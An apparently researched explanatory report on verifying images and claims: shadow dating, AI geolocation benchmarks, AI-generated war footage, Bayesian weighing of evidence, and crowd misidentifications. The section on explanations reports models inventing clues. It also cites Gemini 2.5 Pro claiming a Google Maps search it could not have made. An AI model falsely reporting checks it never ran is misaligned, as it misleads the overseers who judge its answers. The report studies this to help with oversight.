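In the example, the sun's direction changes by about nine degrees between 20 March and 5 April. Measuring it to within four or five degrees either way would give a date range about as wide as the BBC's. But the sun passes through nearly every declination twice a year, so it follows almost the same path on a date in late March as on one in September. For the Cameroon video, the seasonal footpath ruled September out. The sun's path also barely changes from year to year, so the year had to come from the buildings rather than the shadows.

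Checking a claimed time is easier than finding an unknown one. The investigator enters the claimed place, date and hour, gets a single expected position for the sun, and compares it with the shadow. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 program that worked out the sun's position from one shadow and flagged 91.5% of photographs with a false time or place. A photograph taken at the claimed hour on the same day a year earlier would still pass.

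### How well AI finds the place

AI systems have improved quickly at geolocation, though not steadily. In 2023, Bellingcat found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could imitate investigators' strategies but couldn't locate images on its own, according to GIJN. In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests using its staff's holiday photographs, and three OpenAI models did better than Google Lens, a standard tool for locating photos. Lens still beat most of the other models.

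Two months later Bellingcat repeated the comparison with newer models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode, a search tool, did best, while GPT-5 did considerably worse than the OpenAI model that had ranked first in June. One photograph showed a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models gave the location as Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 placed it on a beach in France, and only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. The ranking is rough because the test used just 20 photographs, but the test shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task.

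In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat. They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 23 models on Google Street View scenes, letting them turn, zoom and move along the road before answering. Forty-two of the scenes came from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players mark a street scene's location on a map. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 kilometres.

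Human players had one minute and a map, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Counting the better of two guesses also inflates the human score. Some models scored badly because they ran out of steps or declined to guess. When Mao and colleagues stopped the models from moving, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646, so a good part of its gap with the humans came from how it used its steps.

The more important limit for investigators is precision. On questions that asked for the name of a place, the five strongest models identified the country in 82% to 89% of cases but the street in only 27% to 45%. There were only 11 street questions, so the street range represents three to five correct answers. An answer that is 200 kilometres off can still be a valuable lead because it narrows the search to a region, but it can't show which building a missile hit. Investigators therefore gain most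 by letting a model suggest places and then comparing those places with satellite images themselves.

Models are worse at working out when a photograph was taken than where. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models, mostly from 2025, on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. The best scores were 78% for naming the country and 34% for giving the local time to within an hour. CJR reported that the chatbots in the Tow Center's test were also better at locations than dates. A program that applies the shadow formula would avoid some of these errors, provided someone measures the shadow correctly and knows where the photograph was taken.

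### Right answers with poor reasons

An overseer who can't judge a location directly may want to read the model's reasons instead. To test how good those reasons are, Talreja and colleagues had three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu, write down the clues they used to locate 500 street scenes from the game. All three wrote about the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, which produced 800 explanations.

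The researchers then asked models to locate the same scenes and explain how. A separate language model compared each point in a model's explanation with every point in the expert's, and vice versa. The score, out of 100, combines how closely the model's points matched the expert's with how much of the expert's explanation the model covered.

| | Explanation score | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
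| Human experts | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best small open model | 29.1 | 69% |
| Reasons written without seeing the photo | 18.1 | – |

The experts scored only 57 because they often noticed different clues, so 57 is a fairer target for the models than 100. The leading models came close to the experts at identifying the country but not at explaining their answers, and the more accurate models didn't necessarily give better explanations. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of the leading models but was the least accurate.

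The bottom row is a baseline in which the researchers told a language model the country and city but didn't show it the photograph. Its reasons still partly matched the experts', because anyone who knows that a scene is in Norway can guess that it might contain snow poles. The small open models scored only 4 to 11 points higher than this baseline, even though they could see the picture.

Talreja and colleagues found several kinds of error:

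- **Misattribution:** the feature is real but doesn't identify the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post with an orange reflector as definitive evidence of Germany. The scene was in Czechia.
- **Hallucination:** the feature isn't in the picture. Models described road signs in a specific language where there were none.
- **False tool use:** the model cites a check that it couldn't have made. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed a location, but it had no access to any tools.
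- **Irrelevance:** the statement is true of almost anywhere, such as a blue sky with white clouds.
- **Missed details:** the model overlooks small features that an expert would see by looking closely, such as the yellow and black stripes at the ends of a bridge in Panama.

In the Google Maps example, the model named the correct country, Ukraine, so an overseer who marked only the answer would have given the model full credit for a search that never happened.

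Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the experts mostly because it missed clues, so the gap shouldn't be read as a measure of dishonesty. The points it made matched an expert's nearly as well as another expert's did (52 against 55), but it covered much less of what the experts had noticed (38 against 65). The scoring model compared texts without using the photograph, so it couldn't directly detect an invented clue, and its scores for individual explanations differed from those of human graders by about 12 points on average. The experts also sometimes used a compass, which the models didn't have.

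An overseer can still use an explanation by checking, for each clue, whether the feature is in the picture and whether it distinguishes this place from others. Anyone can check the first by looking, but the second may need a reference source, such as a guide to roadside posts. If the reasons fail these checks, the location may still be right, and comparing the picture with satellite images can settle the question. Geolocation is a relatively easy case because this comparison is available. Bad reasons are a much bigger problem when an overseer has no separate way to confirm the answer.

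### Asking a model to confirm a place

Investigators would save time if a model could also confirm where a photograph was taken. Zhang and Wang tested this by showing five models street photographs and asking whether each was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 70% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones. When the researchers substituted a picture from another continent, the models accepted only 5% of the claims, which shows that they were using the photographs.

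The models did worst when the false location was close to the real one. Zhang and Wang scored how well the models told true claims from false ones, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 is the conventional threshold for useful discrimination. For false places between 150 and 300 metres away, the models together scored 0.33 and the best scored 0.68. Their stated confidence was little help, since they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to 84% of the false claims they accepted. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It accepted only 13% of the false claims, and was seldom confident when it did, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

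The models received only the name of the place, with no map or picture of it, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. An investigator confirming a location compares the photograph with a satellite image. The result is a good reason not to accept a chatbot's yes to "Is this near the station?", but it is weak evidence of how well the same models would compare two pictures.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a true but vague hint, such as "I took this photo near" a certain landmark, and asked where the photo was taken. About a quarter of the answers just named the landmark. When the picture contained little that identified the place, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the landmark was. A warning that the hint might be inaccurate raised accuracy by about four points when the picture was informative and made no measurable difference otherwise.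 The researchers also had three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence before answering, with categories adapted from Talreja and colleagues. This didn't measurably change the models' accuracy, so a longer list of evidence is not a sign of a better answer.

### Real places in fake videos

Even a perfect geolocation shows only that a picture matches a place. After Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, a clip soon circulated, apparently from a security camera, that showed the entrance exploding. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among the outlets that used it and later removed it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) concluded that the clip was probably an AI fake.

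The clip would have passed most checks of its location, because somebody had probably made it from a real photograph of the gate. The strike was real, so reports from Tehran seemed to support it. The evidence against the clip came from its date and source. DW found a photograph from 2023 that matched it down to the missing tiles beside the entrance. The shrubs were bare in both, as they would be in winter, but had leaves in genuine pictures taken after the strike. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thought someone had probably turned the old picture into a video with an AI tool. He noted that heavy compression made the clip hard to analyse. ABC News pointed out that the label "CAMERA 07" was in English, although most people in Iran speak Farsi.

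In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the clip to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X. One of them posted it at 12:05 Tehran time, while the strikes were reportedly still going on and about a minute before the first genuine video of the aftermath the researchers found on X. They concluded that the operation was premeditated and that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. The timing alone suggests premeditation but doesn't prove it, because Human Rights Watch put the first strike at 11:17, and 48 minutes might have been enough to animate an old photograph. The researchers also relied on other evidence, including a professionally edited second video that the same account posted within an hour of the last strike.

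Another video from the same war is harder to judge. On 15 June, Iranian state media circulated a recording of a CCTV screen that seemed to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the Tajrish area of Tehran. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened or that it had killed civilians. According to the Reuters Institute, investigators matched the buildings, compared the clip with other footage and declared it genuine, and one of them worked out the coordinates of two explosions. Other experts, using AI detection tools, found local blurring and thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery, and describes the case as unresolved. Both accounts come from staff at WITNESS, which runs the group whose experts suspected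 manipulation.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Matching the street and the explosions is good evidence about the strike, but someone could have altered part of a genuine recording and left the buildings unchanged. A check is evidence of authenticity only if a fake would probably fail it. A forger who starts from a real photograph already has the right skyline, road and gate, but has to take extra care to get the season, the weather and recent damage right.

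WITNESS's tests suggest that chatbots easily miss this distinction. Its staff generated a grainy night-time video and labelled it as CCTV from the Gaza border. ChatGPT gave the coordinates of two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, but did not identify the footage as artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a generated image of Times Square as genuine, citing its landmarks as evidence. In another test, staff added an Arabic sign and military uniforms to a photograph of the 2024 floods in Spain, and Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake. These are a few selected examples from a period when models were changing quickly, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

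In the most useful test, WITNESS edited a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. The edit made the building look intact and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. When staff asked when the picture was taken, Gemini's answer was that the shadows and street activity were consistent with 10:45 in the morning. That may well have been true, but the building was already a ruin on that date. The fire came up only when staff asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. An overseer could ask the same question about any datable feature and look for a dated photograph to check the answer.

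## Deciding how much separate pieces of evidence add

As the fake Evin Prison clip showed, a matching feature is good evidence that a clip is genuine only if a forger would probably have got it wrong. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, quantifies how strong such evidence is. It also explains why investigators insist on corroboration from separate sources, since three reports that agree may be no stronger evidence than one if they share a source.

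### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a single piece of evidence, the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before looking at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose somebody claims that a video was filmed in a certain town, and the video shows a blue bus shelter. If half the videos from that town show such a shelter, and a tenth of videos from elsewhere do, the ratio is 5.

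With several independent clues, the investigator multiplies by each ratio in turn. Starting from 10%, three clues with a ratio of 5 give:

1/9 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 13.9, or a probability of about 93%

Now suppose that the three clues are three news articles, and that all three writers watched the same clip. Once the investigator has counted the clip, the second and third articles would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so each has a ratio of 1:

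1/9 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 0.56, or a probability of about 36%

Someone who counts the clip three times will be 93% sure of a claim that is probably false.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, and how independent two clues are depends on the kind of error being checked for. Two videos of a missile, filmed from different streets on different phones, are good protection against forgery because a forger would have to fake both. They are much weaker protection against an analyst who confuses two types of missile and makes the same mistake with both videos.

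The prior also matters. A ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, but it raises 1% to only about 5%, which is one reason searches through large pools of people produce so many false matches. Investigators seldom know any of these numbers precisely, but they can still ask how likely they would be to see a clue if the claim were false, and whether it adds anything they haven't already counted.

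### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for asking the first of those questions about every clue. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it especially for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered.

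The analyst draws a table with a column for every plausible explanation and a row for each item of evidence, and records in each cell whether the item is consistent with that explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help the analyst choose between them, however striking they are. The analyst then looks for evidence against each explanation, and prefers the one with the least against it rather than the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and writes down what future evidence would change it.

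The table is a rough version of Bayes' rule, because an item that fits all the explanations equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the table leaves out the prior odds, and a clip that is the source for two rows counts twice unless the analyst notices.

Controlled trials have mostly failed to support Heuer's claim that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 24 employees of a research company to use the method or not. All studied the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round.

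To measure bias, the researchers checked whether people who favoured a cause after one round then rated the next round's evidence as more supportive of it. They did, with a correlation of 0.28 among those using the method and 0.36 among the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People gave more weight to evidence that supported their favoured cause, but they rarely misread evidence against it as evidence for it.

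The method did seem to help people who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Among them, the correlation was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it, but those groups contained only seven and five people. Among experienced analysts, the method made no measurable difference. Nobody knows for certain what caused the Iowa explosion, so the trial could measure bias but not accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, by Folker in 1999, in which the method helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not another.

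*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort, using a problem with a known answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel out.

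Listing rival explanations in a table is a sensible way to organise a record, but filling in the table shouldn't by itself make an investigator more confident.

### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where hundreds of people were sheltering from Israeli airstrikes. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, blamed an Israeli strike and said 500 people had died, a figure it later revised. About three and a half hours after the explosion, Israel's military blamed a failed rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

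Many news organisations had already reported the ministry's account. Some early reports blamed a 2,000-pound Israeli bomb, but the small crater later made that implausible. The Reuters Institute's *The Israel-Hamas war highlights the power (and the limits) of open-source reporting* describes the corrections that followed. The New York Times published an editors' note admitting that its report had given readers "an incorrect impression about what was known".

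Investigators then turned to the footage, especially a few seconds of an Al Jazeera livestream that show a projectile exploding in the night sky at 18:59:50, five seconds before the blast at the hospital. *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes*, an explainer from the legal news service JURIST, and Storybench's *The war in Gaza one year later* describe most of the work that this table summarises.

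| Who | What they analysed | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's military | The Al Jazeera clip, aerial video of the damage, and an alleged phone call between Hamas operatives | A failed Islamic Jihad rocket hit the hospital |
| Associated Press (AP) | The same clip, other cameras and satellite images | A rocket broke up in flight and probably hit the hospital |
| Wall Street Journal and CNN | The same clip; the Journal also used other angles | A Palestinian rocket was responsible |
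| Al Jazeera | The same clip and other footage of that evening | An interceptor had destroyed the rocket in the air, and Israeli airstrikes were under way around that time |
| Channel 4 (UK) | Damage on the ground, the phone call and Israel's diagram of the rocket's path | The damage didn't resemble an airstrike that detonates on the ground, but a munition that bursts in the air was possible |
| Earshot, Forensic Architecture and al-Haq | Sound from a video, photographs of the crater and the phone call | The projectile came from the northeast, not the southwest, and somebody had manipulated the call |
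| Washington Post | The available images, with advice from several experts | Nobody could be conclusive without weapon fragments |
| New York Times | The location and path of the projectile in the clip | It came from Israel, exploded a couple of miles from the hospital and didn't cause the blast |

The United States, France, Canada and the United Kingdom also judged either that Israel was probably not responsible or that a rocket from Gaza probably was. France's military intelligence agency said the crater was consistent with a Palestinian rocket carrying about five kilograms of explosive. The US assessment relied partly on intercepted communications. None of the four published enough for outsiders to tell how independent their assessments were of one another or of the clip.

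Israel's military, AP, the Journal and CNN all relied on the livestream, so anyone who counted them as four separate witnesses repeated the mistake in the worked example. When the Times placed the projectile far from the hospital, all four lost that support.

That doesn't refute the explanation that a Palestinian rocket failed, because the evidence from the crater doesn't depend on the clip. The small crater counts strongly against a large bomb that explodes on the ground, but much less against a smaller munition or one that bursts in the air, so it doesn't settle who was responsible. The Times still considered a Palestinian rocket possible, and noted that armed groups had been firing rockets in the area.

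Al Jazeera and the Times both concluded that the projectile in the clip had not hit the hospital, but they disagreed about what it was. Al Jazeera thought it was a rocket from Gaza that an interceptor had destroyed, while the Times concluded that it was launched near a base of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system. They can't both be right, so their agreement that it did not hit the hospital is weaker corroboration than it first appears.

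Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth* accuses open-source researchers of groupthink. In an interview with the network, Idrees Ahmad, an editor at New Lines Magazine and head of journalism at the University of Essex, said that the failed-rocket theory started with a couple of anonymous accounts whose posts looked rigorous. Well-known experts endorsed it, he said, and then had their reputations to protect. In his account, when the Times rejected the clip, people looked for new reasons to keep the conclusion. He also said that AP replaced its original experts with more obscure ones who still supported the theory.

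Al Jazeera was not neutral, since it had filmed the clip and published its own analysis disputing Israel's account. The interview also gives no direct evidence that researchers copied one another's conclusions. People who look at the same clip and crater may agree without pressure to conform. The charge is plausible, but it would apply equally to the first hours after the explosion, when many outlets repeated a single statement from the health ministry.

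Teams that share a copy of the footage, rather than the original, can also miss the same evidence. Malachy Browne, who leads the New York Times' visual investigations, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the case needed the original video, because copies can have a different frame rate and "you can miss an explosion". For example, a flash that lasts a thirtieth of a second may fill one frame of a video at 30 frames per second. A copy at 15 frames per second may leave out that frame, and every team that works from the copy will then miss the flash.

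A year after the explosion, Storybench reported that nobody had established its cause. The direction of the projectile and the authenticity of the phone call were also in dispute. Nadine Ajaka, who led the Washington Post's team, told the Reuters Institute that without fragments the evidence "was always going to be circumstantial". More analysis of the same few videos was unlikely to change that.

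### When several AI models agree

An overseer who gets matching answers from four AI models is in a similar position to an editor reading those early reports, because the models may all have read the same web page. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), for example, four AI agents picked the same result in 92% of World Cup matches. Their probabilities followed the betting market's almost exactly, so all four were more or less repeating the bookmakers' odds.

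A record of each model's searches would show whether several models used the same page, but not whether they picked up the same misconception in training. Such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also made similar mistakes when different companies built them.

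A second model's approval adds less evidence if it tends to accept the same false claims as the first. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a claim starts at even odds, the model's approval raises its probability to 75%. Approval from a second, equally good model would raise it to 90% if the two models were independent. But suppose the second model accepts 95% of the true claims that the first accepted and 80% of the false ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability to 78%.

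Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size counts as at most about 2.6 independent judges.

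*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the majority view isn't always a correct answer, but even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

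Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies didn't help much, since they shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

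Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

### Majority votes and AI judges

If models share errors, a majority vote may be no better than the best model on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that voting did help when eleven models checked whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer. Two people independently labelled 400 of those cases.

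| Task | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Comparing an answer with a reference | 11 | 96.0% | 92.5% |

The last task differs from the others because the models had the correct answer in front of them. Their remaining errors came partly from individual tendencies, such as being too lenient. A majority vote can cancel those out, but it can't correct a false belief that most of the panel shares. Comparing voting with the best single model is also slightly unfair to voting, because an overseer needs some questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

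Mathematics is another favourable case. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among twelve answers that one model produced for each of 30 competition problems. The model's most common answer was right on 11 problems, and the answer chosen by having a model score the candidates was right on 9. The answer that a panel of four different models agreed on was right on 17, the most any method could have achieved with those candidates. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage over the single model's most common answer was not statistically significant.

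Liu attributes the difference to how wrong answers are distributed. Two models that make different mistakes in a calculation usually get different numbers, so agreement on a number is strong evidence that it is correct. The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to any of the 30 competition problems. It unanimously chose a wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and on 14% of the questions in a broad knowledge test, where the models had to choose from a fixed list.

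A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case of a fixed list of answers, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. An overseer checking a figure in a report will therefore probably learn more by asking two models to find the figure separately than by asking both whether it is correct.

Shared errors also distort AI judges' scores. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge favoured models whose answers resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice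 version of the test and the Qwen model 41%. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Pooling the votes of several judges can make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues ran two statistical tests on the votes of ten judges (five small models, each with two prompts). One test treated every vote as independent, and the other allowed for shared errors. In 28% of samples for one type of question, only the test that assumed independence found a significant difference between two sets of responses.

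They suggest measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a vote. Adding weaker models can also help, because their errors overlap less with those of the leading models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote among only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so more independent evidence didn't produce the most accurate vote.

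Disagreement is often more useful to an overseer than agreement. In the invented example, the second model's approval raised the probability from 75% to 78%, but its rejection would have lowered it to 43%. Similarly, in Kohli's panel, 91% of verdicts were correct when all nine models agreed, compared with 63% when at least one disagreed. An overseer with limited time could therefore start with the claims the models disagree on, then check a sample of the others against outside evidence to look for mistakes the models share.

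## Identifying people, and how groups have named the wrong ones

Investigators may work out where and when a video was filmed but still not know who is in it. Identifying a person is harder than locating a building, and a mistake can do much more harm.

### Why people are harder to identify

Investigators can compare a building with satellite images because it stays where it is, but they have no equivalent map of people, who move around, change their clothes and cut their hair. A suspect in surveillance footage may also be wearing a hood and a mask, which leaves little to compare except height, build and way of walking.

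Satellite images cover nearly every street, but an amateur can compare a suspect only with people whose photographs are easy to find. If the right person isn't among them, the search can only produce a wrong name or none. A name can also be ambiguous, because several people often share one. Even a correct identification shows only that someone was there, which may not be a crime.

### How many innocent people match

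Suppose that a camera films a suspect, and that any of 100,000 people could be the person in the footage. A test that compares faces or walks always matches the right person, but it also matches 1 innocent person in 1,000. This sounds like an excellent test. Applied to everyone, it gives:

99,999 × 1/1,000 ≈ 100 innocent matches, plus the right person

Someone who matches therefore has about a 1 in 101 chance of being the right person, or 1%, and the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It is tempting to read the false-match rate of 0.1% as a 99.9% chance of guilt, but the answer depends heavily on how many people could have been the suspect:

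| Possible people | Innocent people who match, on average | Chance that a match is the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1% |

A searcher who stops at the first close match never learns about the hundred other people who also resemble the suspect. Crowds make this worse. If 3,000 people each compare the suspect with 33 different faces, and one comparison in 1,000 gives a false match, they will make 99,000 comparisons and should expect about 99 false matches. They will post those matches, but hardly anyone will post the comparisons that failed.

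A second test that measures something unrelated helps a lot, much more than a second expert's opinion of the same video. Suppose phone records also match 1 innocent person in 1,000, and people who walk like the suspect are no more likely than others to match on phone records. On average, 0.1 innocent people out of 100,000 will pass both tests, so someone who passes both is the right person about 91% of the time.

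Reliable evidence that a person was somewhere else is more useful than either test, because it rules them out however well they match.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Within hours, the FBI asked the public for photographs and videos. The next day, users of the discussion site Reddit opened a forum to look for the bombers in the pictures, and more than 3,000 people had joined by 17 April.

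The FBI published photographs of two suspects on the afternoon of 18 April. Soon afterwards, a Reddit user suggested that one of them was Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Rhode Island, because the two looked alike. Tripathi had been missing for a month, and his photographs were easy to find because his family had been publicising them to help find him. A woman who said she was a classmate tweeted that she saw the resemblance too, and users posted his picture next to the suspect's.

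That night, as police pursued the real bombers, a false claim spread that officers had named Tripathi over the police radio. They had spelled out the surname of another man, who had nothing to do with the bombing. People who already suspected Tripathi took the claim as official confirmation. A BuzzFeed reporter shared a tweet naming him, and many other journalists and news organisations repeated the accusation. One Twitter user wrote that if Tripathi was guilty, Reddit had won a "game-changing victory".

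At noon on 19 April the FBI announced that Tripathi was not a suspect. He had died by suicide on 16 March, a month before the bombing, but his family didn't know this until after his body was found on 23 April. The Reddit users couldn't have known it either, but they could have asked whether anyone had seen him in Boston, or anywhere, since March, and asked for a recording of the radio message. The forum had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but its moderators left the post up.

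For *Run Amok* (2014), Tapia, LaLone and Kim collected about 23.6 million tweets about the bombing and scored how positive or negative the language was. Tweets about Reddit turned sharply negative from 19 April. The paper counts four men wrongly named as suspects, all young and from minority groups. It concludes that the public's participation was ethical but the media's treatment of it was not, because national outlets reported online guesses as fact.

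The tweets give little support to that division of blame. They show how people felt about Reddit, but the analysis didn't trace who passed the name to whom, so the account of the media's role relies mostly on press reports. The paper also gives the wrong date and place for Tripathi's death.

TCU Magazine's *Crowdsourcing Can Lead to Solving Crimes with Police* describes how Johnny Nhan, Laura Huey and Ryan Broll studied the top-voted comments in Reddit's threads about the bombing. They found that some commenters had real expertise. A user with a military background explained how the devices worked, and others recognised a type of rubber or details of a suspect's hat. Because these contributions were about objects, other people could check them against a manual or a catalogue. But the votes measured what readers found convincing, which could include a false resemblance.

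### The January 6 pipe bombs

On the evening of 5 January 2021, the day before supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, somebody placed pipe bombs near the Republican and Democratic headquarters in Washington. The bombs did not explode. According to OPB's *Still on the hunt, the FBI shares new details about pipe bombs* (2025), over the next four years the FBI conducted 1,000 interviews and reviewed 39,000 video files and about 600 tips without identifying the person in the footage.

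On 8 November 2025 the conservative outlet Blaze News named a former Capitol Police officer in its story *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber*. The story, which Blaze News later retracted, relied mainly on gait analysis, the study of how a person walks. An unnamed analyst used software to compare the suspect with videos of the officer on duty and playing football. The software gave a 94% match, which the analyst raised to as much as 98% based on his own observations.

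The story didn't report how many other people would score 94%, and without that figure nobody can turn the score into a probability. Even if the software matched only 6% of innocent people, it would match 6,000 out of 100,000. The American Bar Association said in 2023 that gait analysis can support other evidence but can't identify a suspect, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*. It cautioned that video quality and temporary medical problems can severely affect the result.

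Two more unnamed sources agreed with the match, but they had seen the same videos and the software's result. Nobody else could repeat the analysis, because the Blaze used footage that the FBI hadn't released and didn't publish it. Law&Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell* reports that Steve Baker, the lead reporter, later said he had simply been looking at "two people that I had seen on video with a similar gait". If that resemblance led him to the officer, the software was measuring the same resemblance and was not a separate test of his suspicion.

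Some of the other evidence didn't depend on her walk. The officer was 5 feet 7 inches tall, which matched the FBI's estimate for the suspect but is a common height. More strikingly, she had lived next door to a man who had bought a transit card that the suspect allegedly used. Days later, in The Daily Wire's *There's A New Development To The Blaze's Jan 6 Pipe Bomb Story*, the man said that a friend, not his neighbour, had used the card. He spoke anonymously, so his account is only modest evidence, but the Blaze story doesn't mention asking him.

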